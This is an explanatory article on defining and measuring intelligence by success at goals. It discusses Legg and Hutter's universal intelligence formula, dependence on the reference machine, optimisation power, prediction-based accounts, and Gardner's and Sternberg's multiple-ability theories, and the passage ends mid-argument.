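# Forecasting, problem solving, making artefacts and influencing people as measures of intelligence

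## What it means to measure intelligence by a goal

Psychologists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. This definition applies to people, animals, groups and machines, and researchers call whatever they are measuring an *agent*. Modern intelligence testing began in 1905, when the French psychologist Alfred Binet set children 30 short tasks, such as counting coins and comparing weights, and compared each child's result with those of other children the same age. Researchers now also score forecasts, attempts at unfamiliar puzzles, stories and drawings, and efforts to change people's minds. Success means something different in each case. Researchers disagree about whether all these scores reflect one underlying quantity, and about how much of a good score is due only to knowledge and resources the agent already had.

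### A definition without a number

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the best-known wording: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The two computer scientists reached it by collecting other people's definitions, and they printed about 70 of these in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). In most of them, an agent interacts with its surroundings, succeeds or fails by some objective, and can adapt when the objective or the surroundings change. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, for example, defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want in life within your own culture, so school grades are the test for one person and basketball for another.

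Some definitions in the collection fit less well. Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" describes a faculty without naming a goal, and Edwin Boring held in 1923 that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Researchers have not agreed on a definition since. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compared six candidates, from IQ scores to learning efficiency, and concluded that the best account combines accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from it. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar division between prediction and "steering". Goals are hard to keep out of either account, because an agent can benefit or steer well only in relation to something it is trying to achieve.

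The definition by itself yields no number. Somebody first has to fix a goal, a situation and a score.

Thomas Malone, who directs the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, illustrated the need for a goal in *Thomas Malone on Building Smarter Teams*, a 2013 interview with strategy+business. Suppose someone takes a multiple-choice IQ test and colours in the dots to make an attractive pattern. The score will probably be low, but only because the examiner assumed a goal that the person did not have. The problem is worse with animals, because nobody can explain the task to them. Experimenters reward the behaviour they want with food, but they cannot easily tell whether an animal failed to solve the task or failed to learn what the task was, as Legg and Hutter point out.

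The goal need not be one that the agent holds. In Malone's other example, an observer might call a crowd on a New York pavement intelligent for spreading out evenly, although each pedestrian only wants to get somewhere without a collision. The choice of goal can also reverse a ranking. Legg and Hutter remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if success were measured by survival or number of offspring. Bingley, Haslam and Wiles (2024) accept in *Socially-Minded Intelligence* that researchers must specify the goals that intelligence relates to before they can measure it. Their definition leaves out the ability to choose high-level goals, which they concede people normally count as part of human intelligence.

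The situation matters as much. Bingley and colleagues imagine plane crash survivors on a desert island, whose chances of getting home may depend less on anyone's IQ than on whether they can work together and split up when the task demands it. The situation also includes the time allowed. Anyone can open a combination lock by trying every combination, so opening it within five minutes tests something different from opening it eventually. Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly but doesn't yet know enough to do many things, so the answer depends on how long the tester is prepared to wait.

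A test also needs a rule for turning results into a number. An IQ score compares a person's result with those of a larger group, whose average is set at 100. Legg and Hutter reject this rule for machines because some machines outperform others by many orders of magnitude and because the comparison group changes as technology advances. A program's score could therefore fall even if the program stayed the same. If a test covers several areas, the rule must also set how much each one counts. Different cultures value different abilities, and Legg and Hutter doubt that any weighting could make comparisons across cultures truly objective.

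### Specialised and general intelligence

In *Superminds*, an interview for the consultancy Deloitte (Guszcza and Schwartz, 2019), Malone uses the same definition to distinguish *specialised intelligence*, the ability to achieve specific goals in specific situations, from *general intelligence*, which means succeeding at many different goals in many different situations. His example of specialised intelligence was IBM's Watson, a program that beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could not play noughts and crosses. He added that a five-year-old had more general intelligence than the most advanced computer programs. That comparison describes the software of the 2010s and is now out of date, but the distinction does not depend on it. Malone and Woolley (2020), in *Collective Intelligence*, also apply the distinction to groups, which can be good at one thing or at many.

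A *goal-specific measure* is a score for how well an agent achieves one kind of goal, which can cover many different tasks. Somebody with a good record of forecasting rain in one town has shown specialised intelligence. A good record of forecasting elections, epidemics and exchange rates shows broader intelligence, but it doesn't show whether the forecaster can write a song. Most actual scores fall somewhere between measuring specialised and general intelligence, and the person measuring decides how wide a range must be to count as wide.

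Success at a wide range of tasks can also be a misleading measure of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet divides Legg and Hutter's sentence into two parts. "Achieving goals" concerns skill at particular tasks, and "in a wide range of environments" concerns generality and adaptation. He distinguishes the skill an agent already has from its ability to acquire new skill. An agent might do well at a hundred tasks because it adapts easily or because someone trained it on each one, and its results would look the same either way.

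### Four kinds of goal

Forecasting, solving problems, making things and influencing people are four kinds of goal that cover much of what people mean when they call an agent intelligent. These goals differ in what counts as success, who or what judges it, and how long that judgement takes.

| Goal | Everyday example | What counts as success | What or who decides | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
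| Forecasting | Saying on Monday how likely rain is on Tuesday | Accuracy: stated probabilities close to what happens | The world: it rains or stays dry | When the event is due: a day for rain, decades for some forecasts |
| Problem solving | Getting into the house after losing the key | A working solution to a problem that is new to the solver | A check: the door opens or it does not | Usually at once |
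| Making an artefact | Writing a song for a friend's wedding | Something both new and valuable | A panel of judges, or the people who use or enjoy the thing | Days to years, and opinion may change later |
| Influencing people | Persuading a neighbour to have a flu jab | A change in what others believe or do, caused by the agent | The audience, through its later beliefs and actions | Minutes for a stated opinion, months for lasting conduct |

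Forecasting is the most impartial of the four measures, because whether it rained is not a matter of taste. But a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. A dry day doesn't make a 70% forecast of rain wrong, because three in ten days with that forecast should be dry. Telling a good forecaster from a lucky one takes many forecasts, and for questions about the distant future, nobody can wait to learn enough of the outcomes.

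Checking whether a problem has been solved takes little time or effort, provided that somebody can recognise a solution. *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, Woolley's chapter for the OECD, describes a test for teams in which some items have demonstrably correct answers, such as unscrambling a word. Other items in the same part of the test ask teams to rate the quality of poems or photographs, and the tester has to use judgement to assess the answers. The problem must also be new to the person, which makes a test hard to repeat. Legg and Hutter want a good test to give about the same score if a person sits it again soon afterwards, but a person who has solved a puzzle once will solve it faster the next day from memory, so the tester needs new problems of equal difficulty every time.

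The newness of things people make is easier to measure than their value. In the brainstorming part of Woolley's test, scorers count a team's unique ideas and check how often each idea appears among those of all the other teams. Rarer ideas score higher for creativity. Rarity is a reasonable stand-in for newness, but a rare idea can also be useless, and judging usefulness takes people who know what the thing is for. The psychologist Howard Gardner included value in his definition of an intelligence as the ability to solve problems or create products "that are valued within one or more cultural settings". By that definition, how much intelligence a song shows could depend on where it is judged.

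Influence is measured by what the audience does. If a neighbour gets the jab after someone urges her to, that looks like success, but she may have booked it already. A fair measure therefore needs an estimate of what people would have done anyway, usually from a similar group whom the agent never approached. Talking a neighbour out of a sound belief also counts as much as talking her into one. Woolley's test contains little that resembles persuasion. The closest item is a game in which each group member picks a number without communicating, and the payment depends partly on the lowest number picked. That seems to reward trust in the other members more than the ability to persuade them.

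An agent can have goals other than these four, such as staying healthy, and the four overlap. A new mathematical proof is both a solved problem and an artefact. If a forecast that a bank will fail frightens its customers into withdrawing their money, the forecaster has influenced people and partly caused the outcome used to score the forecast.

### Performance, ability and advantages

Suppose two friends forecast the result of a local election and one comes much closer. She may have been lucky or taken more trouble this time. She may be the better forecaster, in which case she will probably come closer again next year. Or she may work for one of the candidates and have seen the private polls. A single score is compatible with all three explanations, yet people routinely read it as evidence that she is the better forecaster.

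To get from performance on the day to a lasting ability, a tester can repeat the measurement or lengthen the test, so that chance variation averages out. Effort is harder to remove. The psychologist Cyril Burt wrote that in measuring a child's intelligence "we try to rule out the effects of the child's zeal, interest, industry", which is an aspiration more than a procedure. Hans Eysenck gave the different things separate names. His intelligence A is the biological basis of mental ability, B is what shows in real life together with everything that affects it there, and C is the level of performance on tests. Testers observe C. Much of the argument about intelligence concerns how far C licenses conclusions about A or B. (Eysenck's letters do not match performance, ability and advantages exactly, since a lasting ability might owe a good deal to upbringing and so belong partly to B.)

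Separating ability from starting advantages is harder still. Legg and Hutter call most standard intelligence tests *static* because they record what a person knows and can solve now. A person with a great capacity to learn but little schooling will do badly, and they argue that it would be a mistake to call that person unintelligent if the capacity to learn is what matters. In a *dynamic* test, the tester instead sets a problem, gives feedback on the attempt, sets another, and watches how the person adapts. Dynamic tests take more of the tester's time, and the longer interaction leaves more room for the tester's bias. They also reduce the problem without removing it, since earlier experience can help somebody learn faster.

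Advantages other than intelligence matter most when the goal is to influence people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, argues that power in the real world comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and much less from clever scheming. His example is Donald Trump, whose power rests on a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. A president can move more people by giving an order than an eloquent private citizen can by speaking. If we measured intelligence by influence without adjusting for authority, we would attribute that difference to the president's intelligence.

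The obvious way to correct for these advantages is to subtract them, but Bingley and colleagues argue that the measure should include help from other people. A test that forbids collaboration underestimates someone who normally solves problems with others, and it may overestimate a habitual loner, because it leaves out the situations in which company would have helped. Bingley and colleagues propose a score that combines a person's social skills with their "social resources", meaning how far the people nearby share an identity and goals with that person. As they note, a person can therefore become more intelligent in this sense just by joining a better group.

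Whether success that comes from contacts counts as intelligence is partly a matter of definition, and the use of the score can settle it in a given case. An employer who needs good forecasts next month has little reason to care whether they come from talent or contacts, as long as the contacts will still be there. But a school with only a few training places should care a great deal, because contacts are weak evidence of who would learn most.

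### The factor *g*

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as reading, also tend to do well on others, such as mathematics or rotating shapes in the mind. The British psychologist Charles Spearman summarised these positive correlations in a single factor, which he called *g*, for "general intelligence". A person's *g* is estimated from scores on many different tests, and someone with a high *g* need not come top in any of them. *g* is not the same thing as general intelligence in Malone's sense. An observer could in principle establish that an agent achieves a wide range of goals by watching that agent alone, whereas *g* is derived from differences among many people and has no meaning for an agent with nobody to compare it to. This distinction does not settle how strong the evidence for *g* is, or whether *g* extends to forecasts, artefacts and influence.

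One view is that all four measures reflect a single quantity, such as Legg and Hutter's *universal intelligence*, which sums an agent's expected success over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Another is that the measures reflect several abilities rather than a single quantity, which is close to Malone's picture of intelligence as a space with many dimensions. A third, mostly from Chollet, is that a score for any of the four goals is weak evidence of intelligence until it is adjusted for the experience and resources behind it.

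## The view that one quantity lies behind every goal

A forecaster, a puzzle solver, a songwriter and a campaigner all have to choose among many possible actions without knowing for certain what will follow. Anyone who was very good at learning what leads to what, and at choosing accordingly, should therefore do well at all four. On this view, a forecasting record and a persuasion record both measure the same ability, and differences between them come from luck, training and circumstances.

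Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is the most ambitious version of this view. It gives every agent a single score and comes with a description of one procedure that could in principle pursue any goal.

### Turning goals into rewards

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) replace the goal with a number. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent's only aim is to collect as much reward as possible. They argue that this is less restrictive than it sounds, because anything can trigger the reward. Similarly, an animal trainer can use the same treats to teach any trick.

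In their Two Coins Game, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time, and always guessing two wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count will eventually notice and change the guess.

That game is already a simple kind of forecasting. For weather forecasts, the action would be stating a probability of rain, and the reward would be higher the closer that probability was to what happened. For problem solving, the agent would be rewarded when it solved the puzzle. For a song, the actions would be choosing the notes, and a simulated panel of judges would give the reward. For influence, the actions would be sending messages, the environment would include the readers, and the reward would depend on what they then believed or did.

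Legg and Hutter think that seemingly any game, problem or test will fit this format, and they are probably right. They consider creativity relevant only if it makes a measurable difference to performance in some environment. But a panel of jazz musicians and a panel of wedding guests would be different environments, and somebody still has to decide how much each matters.

The measure also has to add up rewards over time. Suppose one agent receives 0.9 on every turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then receives 1.0 on every turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. To avoid a separate setting for patience, Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each environment's definition then determines how much early success counts.

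### The formula

Legg and Hutter write the universal intelligence of an agent π as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π collects in environment μ, averaged over chance. It lies between 0 and 1.

The sign Σ means that these values, once weighted, are added up over every environment that a computer could simulate, including random ones whose probabilities a computer could work out. The sum covers so many environments because success in a single one can be luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?". Saying yes wins the note, so by the 13th note any sensible player says yes, but this time the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said no and lived, but across many environments, players who spot patterns do better.

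K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because people generally think it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the fifth.

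A simple environment, meaning one with a short program, can still be hard, while an extremely complicated one is easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

The formula separates general from specialised intelligence. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had a very high V in chess, but chess is one environment with a modest weight, and Deep Blue could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, because that program gets at least a little reward in a huge number of environments.

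AIXI, an idealised agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. On every turn it considers all the environments that fit its experience, gives the simpler ones more credence, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No real computer could run AIXI, partly because no program can calculate K for every environment.

AIXI matters to the argument because it shows that a single ability could produce success at forecasting, puzzles, songs and persuasion, since it would use the same procedure for each. A total alone proves very little. Adding a person's height to their bank balance, for example, does not reveal a quantity behind both. Whether any person or actual machine works like AIXI is a separate, empirical question.

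Universal intelligence includes persuading a neighbour and writing a wedding song, but the weights make each of them count for almost nothing. A program that simulates a human audience will be far longer than one that tosses two coins. If it is 100 bits longer, its weight is smaller by a factor of about 10^30. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that short programs contribute by far the most to the sum, and they wonder whether humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses, would score very highly.

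### How the ranking depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, the language corresponds to a *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Suppose, for example, that there are only two environments, a guessing game that tests forecasting and a bargaining game that tests influence. On machine 1, the guessing game takes a 1-bit program and the bargaining game takes a 2-bit program, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/4. On machine 2, the lengths, and therefore the weights, are swapped.

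| Agent | Score in guessing game | Score in bargaining game | Total on machine 1 | Total on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.575 |

A is more intelligent on machine 1 and B is more intelligent on machine 2, although neither agent has changed.

The choice of machine matters a great deal to a ranking, although mathematicians usually regard it as harmless. Any such machine can imitate any other with a translator program, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to every length. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter for a string whose shortest program is a million bits long, but in the toy case a shift of one bit for each game was enough to reverse the ranking.

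Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as highly as any agent can. On that machine, a very short program describes an environment that gives zero reward for ever once an agent departs from the favoured agent's behaviour, so that environment outweighs nearly everything else. Conversely, an agent with the highest possible score on one machine can do badly on another. AIXI has the highest score on its own machine, but it can score close to zero on a machine that puts most of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to permanent zero reward and any other first action leads to permanent full reward.

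Leike and Hutter also considered the case where AIXI's own assumptions come from a bad machine. If AIXI starts out nearly certain that leaving some routine means zero reward for ever, it won't leave while the routine still gives a little reward, so it never learns that the belief is false. Told to predict a string of 0s and 1s, it could go on getting only a third of them right, worse than guessing at random.

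Bad starting assumptions do much less harm to forecasting than to the other three goals. A forecaster sees whether it rained no matter what the forecast was, so mistaken assumptions eventually get corrected. When a string follows a rule that a computer could compute, changing the machine alters the ideal predictor's number of mistakes by at most a fixed amount. (AIXI also predicts well if it cares only about the next reward, since threats about the future then don't affect its choices.) An agent that has to act sees only the results of the actions it took, so if it has written off a style of music or a group of voters, it might never learn that it was wrong.

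Legg and Hutter had already conceded in 2007 that the measure's rankings could change with the machine. They suggested allowing only simple machines, and they expected that switching between these would make little difference to agents that can handle a wide range of environments. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to derive one in 2010 from how easily machines can imitate each other, and found that the calculation has no stable solution.

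Another suggestion is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some agreed machine. Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the argument to the choice of the agreed machine. The restriction may also rule out little. By their figures, when the permitted error is 1/1,024, one of the translators for a rigged machine needs only 10 bits, and the other is short whenever the favoured behaviour is easy to describe, such as doing nothing.

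A more practical reply is to choose the questions carefully. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo developed the C-Test, in which people continue series such as a, d, g, j. Every item has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, so the result depends less on the machine. But the C-Test covers only continuing and completing patterns, the part of the problem where the machine already mattered least.

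The objection does not show that ordinary machines give wildly different results for ordinary agents, and a large enough gap between two agents would probably survive most reasonable choices. The objection is much more damaging when each agent is better at a different goal. If one person forecasts better and another persuades better, the weights determine who is more intelligent, and the theory offers no neutral way to set them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have no doubt that general intelligence exists. Yet in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that there is no mature formal theory of generality and that they cannot offer a way to quantify environments. They mention Legg and Hutter's definition only in a note.

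Even with an agreed machine, a high total would not guarantee a good result at any one of the four goals. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent with built-in knowledge of the Earth would do better on Earth than AIXI, and that nobody would want to ride in a car that AIXI was driving. Legg and Hutter had already accepted in 2006 that, in a given environment, some other agent might beat a highly intelligent one, especially early on, while the intelligent one is still learning.

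### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a different single quantity, *optimisation power*, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a blog post from October 2008. Optimisation power measures how unlikely it is that chance would produce an outcome the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved. It equals the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the share of all possible outcomes that rank at least that high.

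Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes. The best one would happen by chance once in 1,024 times, so an agent that achieves it scores 10 bits. The second-best outcome is worth 9 bits, because two outcomes are at least that good, and anything just inside the top half is worth about 1 bit. The calculation is the same whether the outcomes are chess positions, tunes or election results.

Yudkowsky's measure avoids Legg and Hutter's sum over environments, but it needs other inputs, including the agent's preferences, which an observer has to know or infer. Any particular series of 30 coin tosses has a probability of one in 2^30, so an observer who decided afterwards that somebody had wanted exactly that series could credit them with 30 bits. To guard against this, Yudkowsky lets an observer posit a mind with preferences only if doing so improves predictions of what happens next.

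The other is a baseline for what chance would do, which causes much the same trouble as the reference machine. Suppose only one five-letter word will complete a poem. Finding it is worth about 23.5 bits compared with typing letters at random, but only 13 bits compared with picking at random from a list of 8,192 five-letter words. Yudkowsky noticed a version of this problem in how people judge machines. People treat solutions that are obvious to them as the starting point, so a program that finds one gets almost no credit, even if a chimpanzee could never have found it. Bits can therefore serve as a shared unit for the four goals only if the baselines are comparable.

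One reader of the post also complained that the measure ignores the number of attempts. Somebody who tries 1,024 options at random and keeps the best has about a 63% chance of including the very best one, and would then earn 10 bits without understanding anything. Another reader asked how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, which also help people to achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as raw bits in any one domain. That definition again requires dividing by resources and deciding which domains to include.

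Forecasting fits this measure awkwardly. A good weather forecaster steers only the accuracy of the forecast and does not change the chance of rain.

### Prediction as the core

Some researchers think the single quantity is prediction. One argument comes from animals. Nerves and muscles take time to respond, so a lion has to leap at where the antelope will be, or it will miss. Another comes from *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense and corrects itself when it is wrong.

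Chen counts Tjøstheim and Stephens (2022) among those who hold that predictive ability is a good approximation of intelligence. According to Chen, Gamez (2025) goes further, arguing that predictive ability and the ability to achieve goals are equivalent in AI systems. If a system has a single goal, its output can be treated as a prediction of the right answer, so predicting accurately is the same as achieving the goal. Gamez also notes that many intelligence tests ask people to predict the next item in a series. Chen doubts that the equivalence holds once a system has several goals or sets its own.

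A result about text also supports the prediction view. Legg and Hutter explain that a program that predicts human dialogue extremely well must know which replies are plausible at each point, and that it could use this knowledge to produce replies of its own and hold a conversation that passes for human.

Chen's main objection is that prediction alone leaves out what an agent does with the prediction. If two people correctly predict rain and only one takes an umbrella, a definition of intelligence as just prediction makes them equally intelligent, along with a weather-forecasting system that has the same record. Chen's definition therefore also requires the ability to benefit from a prediction, which Chen calls "gainability". This ability consists of coming up with possible actions and judging how good the resulting situations would be.

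Chen argues that coming up with actions is separate from prediction. You should be able to predict the next stage of a chess game equally well whether you are playing or watching on television, but only the player has to find a move. Chen treats creativity as part of coming up with actions. A student who thinks of ten ways to solve a mathematical problem is more likely to find an elegant one than a student who thinks of one or two.

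Critics of gainability, including Tjøstheim and Stephens, leave it out largely because it depends on the observer's opinion. An animal licking its wound looks clever to someone who thinks licking helps the wound heal and foolish to someone who thinks it causes infection. Chen accepts this subjectivity and replies that the ordinary concept of intelligence has always included some. That may be true, but prediction was attractive in large part because it relied less on the observer's opinion. The person without the umbrella might enjoy getting wet, for example, so an observer could be wrong to count it as a loss. Including gain also means there are at least two quantities, so comparing an accurate forecaster who has few ideas with an inventive person who forecasts badly again requires a set of weights.

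### Prediction and steering

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares centre their account on a similar division between *prediction*, which is anticipating what will happen, and *steering*, which is bringing about a chosen outcome.

They argue that prediction has essentially one good score. The obvious rule, which scores a forecaster in proportion to the probability given to what actually happened, rewards overconfidence. Someone who is 80% sure of a blue sky and says so scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, but would score 0.8 by claiming to be 100% sure. (The supplement gives 0.64 instead of 0.68 because it omits the second term.) Using the logarithm of the probability removes the incentive to exaggerate. Other rules do this too, including the Brier score, but only the logarithm also gives the same total whether the colour of the sky and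 the wetness of the ground are treated as one combined question or two separate ones.

This makes the scoring of each answer fairly objective, but someone still has to choose the questions. The supplement's example of a good predictor is the stock market, which predicts short-term share prices far better than any individual and predicts little else. Comparing it with a good forecaster of epidemics would require deciding how much share prices and epidemics matter. Prediction therefore still has the weighting problem, though in a milder form.

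Agents that steer can also differ in where they are trying to go. Ending up with a pineapple pizza is a success only for someone who likes pineapple. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which says roughly, in their summary, that any agent that pursues some outcomes over others is either wasting resources or behaving as if it had a set of probabilities and a *utility function*. The utility function describes how the agent trades outcomes off against each other. Evidence can show that the probabilities were wrong, but not that the utility function was. As two agents get better at predicting, their predictions will tend to converge, whereas two opposing generals can both get better at steering without agreeing any more about who should win.

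Some of the skill in steering is the same whatever the destination. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an instructor can teach people to drive wherever they want to go.

Prediction also involves steering. Forecasting is the purest case of prediction among the four goals, yet it takes planning. To predict the physical world well, a scientist may have to design an experiment, realise halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and get them. Even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering.

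### Whether the other three goals reduce to prediction

Problem solving comes closest to being a form of prediction. Chen suggests that answering a test question amounts to predicting the best answer, and in a loose sense it does. But suppose someone has to find two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633. If they can multiply, they can predict exactly what any proposed pair will give, yet they still have to search for 89 and 97. One could call the search "predicting the solution", but that would make all problem solving prediction by definition, without explaining any of it.

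The gap is wider for artefacts. A record producer might predict perfectly which songs the public will love and never write one. With unlimited random tunes and unlimited time, that producer could pick out a masterpiece, so perfect prediction of taste plus enough search would be sufficient in principle. In practice, nearly all random tunes are worthless, and the scarce ability is proposing candidates worth judging. Making something new adds a further difficulty. Predicting existing songs well means knowing what usually comes next. An artist may need that knowledge to avoid the usual continuation, but the decision to avoid it comes from the artist's goal.

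Influence depends on prediction in a similar way. Someone who could predict exactly how a neighbour would react to every possible remark could choose the one most likely to persuade her to have the flu jab, or the one most likely to talk her out of it. But knowing that she would listen only to her own doctor is of limited use to someone who is not her doctor and cannot get the doctor's help.

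## The view that there are several abilities and no single quantity

On this view, intelligence consists of several abilities, and one number need not describe how well someone does at all of them. Forecasting, solving problems, composing and persuading make different demands, which would explain why a good election forecaster may write dull songs or a persuasive campaigner may be hopeless at puzzles. Support for the view comes from psychologists who have looked for separate abilities in people, and from philosophers who argue that intelligence cannot be measured on a single scale if it is defined as success at many goals.

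### Gardner's eight intelligences

Howard Gardner published the best-known version, the theory of multiple intelligences, in 1983. His definition of an intelligence includes solving problems and creating valued products, so it explicitly covers two of the four goals. Gardner and Moran (2006), in *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory*, list eight intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic (using the body skilfully), naturalist (telling apart plants, animals and weather patterns), interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). Each intelligence works on its own kind of content. Gardner (2026), in *The Dissociation between Linguistic Intelligence and Logical-Mathematical Intelligence*, still holds that standard IQ tests assess only linguistic and logical-mathematical intelligence.

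Davis, Christodoulou and Seider (2011), in *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences*, a chapter they wrote with Gardner, list eight criteria for a separate intelligence:

- Some people, such as prodigies, savants or stroke patients, have it at a level far above or below their other abilities.
- It has its own basis in the brain.
- It develops at its own pace and along its own path.
- It has a plausible evolutionary history, with forerunners in other species.
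- Symbol systems of the kind used in education can capture it.
- Psychometric tests provide evidence for it.
- Psychological experiments can distinguish it from other intelligences.
- It has a core set of mental processes for handling its kind of information.

Gardner has rejected most proposed additions to his list of intelligences. Cooking, for example, combines interpersonal intelligence, used to choose a menu the guests will like, with logical-mathematical intelligence, used to adjust the quantities. By the same reasoning, none of the four goals would count as an intelligence. Forecasting rain would draw on naturalist intelligence, while forecasting an election would probably draw more on interpersonal intelligence. Davis and colleagues note that debaters and poets both need linguistic intelligence, but that a skilled debater will not necessarily be a successful poet. The debater may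 also need logic to structure a case, and the poet may need an ear for music. If Gardner is right, there is good reason to doubt that one ability lies behind all four measures, though this doesn't imply that there are exactly four abilities.

The main psychometric objection is that people who score high on one of the supposedly separate intelligences tend to score high on the others. In *Beyond g*, Visser gave 200 people two tests for each of the eight intelligences, plus a separate test of general cognitive ability. The scores were mostly positively correlated, and a statistical analysis found a large general factor. One of the two tests most closely tied to that factor was a classification task meant to measure naturalist intelligence. The musical tests, the bodily tests and one of the intrapersonal tests did not correlate significantly with general ability.

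Gardner has never denied that *g* exists or that it is useful for some purposes. Davis and colleagues suggest that it might reflect speed, the ability to follow instructions, or the motivation to succeed at an artificial task. Gardner and Moran want testers to observe each intelligence in its natural setting, so that a test of interpersonal intelligence would involve dealing with people instead of filling in a form. This is a reasonable complaint about IQ tests, but it is less convincing against Visser, who included nonverbal measures for most of the intelligences.

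Gardner and Moran add that correlations between intelligences could reflect the way the intelligences interact. This makes the theory hard to refute, because Gardner could explain high correlations as easily as low ones. Davis and colleagues offer a better test, which is that the components of one intelligence, such as rhythm and melody in music, should correlate more strongly with each other than with components of the other intelligences. Gardner has decided not to develop such tests, partly because he fears that schools would use them to label children "music smart" or "interpersonally stupid".

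Critics have also questioned the list of intelligences. White argued in 2006 that a psychologist with a different background would have chosen different criteria and found different intelligences. Davis and colleagues reply that the criteria came from a systematic study of several disciplines, but concede that some subjectivity remains. Brain research has not settled the dispute. *Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education* matches more than 500 studies of brain function to the eight intelligences, but this doesn't show that a list of five or twelve would fit worse. Lynn Waterhouse, in *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth* (2023), calls the idea of independent brain-based intelligences a commonly accepted but unscientific claim.

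### Sternberg's analytical, creative and practical abilities

Robert Sternberg's division of abilities fits the four goals more closely. In *Speculations on the Role of Successful Intelligence in Solving Contemporary World Problems*, Sternberg (2018) holds that people need creative thinking to generate ideas, analytical thinking to judge them, and practical thinking to carry them out and persuade others of their value. He adds wisdom, which directs the other three towards a common good. Making an artefact should depend heavily on creative ability, solving a puzzle on analytical ability, and influencing people on practical ability. No ability obviously corresponds to forecasting, but it involves weighing evidence, which seems mostly analytical.

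Sternberg and his colleagues measure practical ability by testing *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people pick up on the job without being taught. In one item, a subordinate asks a manager how to succeed in business. The test-taker rates several possible answers, such as setting priorities by importance or working on whatever you feel like doing, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. The score depends on how closely the ratings match experts' ratings or the consensus. People with higher scores tend to have higher salaries and better performance ratings.

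The psychologist Linda Gottfredson argued in 2003 that ordinary intelligence tests already measure practical intelligence. Test scores correlate moderately with income and more strongly with occupational prestige, and they also help predict imprisonment and mortality. In her view, what Sternberg calls practical intelligence is just a set of skills that people learn for a specific environment.

Sternberg's best evidence against this is that tacit-knowledge scores explain differences in performance that tests of general ability leave unexplained. Their correlations with intelligence tests range from negative to moderately positive. So ordinary tests miss something, but Gottfredson could accept that, since knowing a job helps people do it. Business managers also score higher than business students on tacit-knowledge tests, as one would expect if those tests mainly measured experience. The evidence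 for a separate ability would be better if people who pick up tacit knowledge quickly in one field also did so in unrelated fields.

Sternberg also points out that IQs rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, but people did not find satisfying solutions to problems such as climate change and organised violence. This is weaker evidence for separate abilities than it may seem. He says that many of these problems arise when people use their intelligence to benefit their own group at the expense of others, which may be a fault in their goals more than in their abilities.

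### The argument against a single scale

Psychologists could in principle discover that one ability explains nearly all the differences between people. A philosophical argument would still apply to comparisons between people, animals and machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who criticised the assumption that AI progresses along a line from narrow ability through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. Their argument against ranking all intelligent beings on one line runs roughly as follows:

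1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and it is more general the more kinds of goal and environment it covers.
2. An agent can be very good at one kind of goal in one environment and very bad at a different goal in another.
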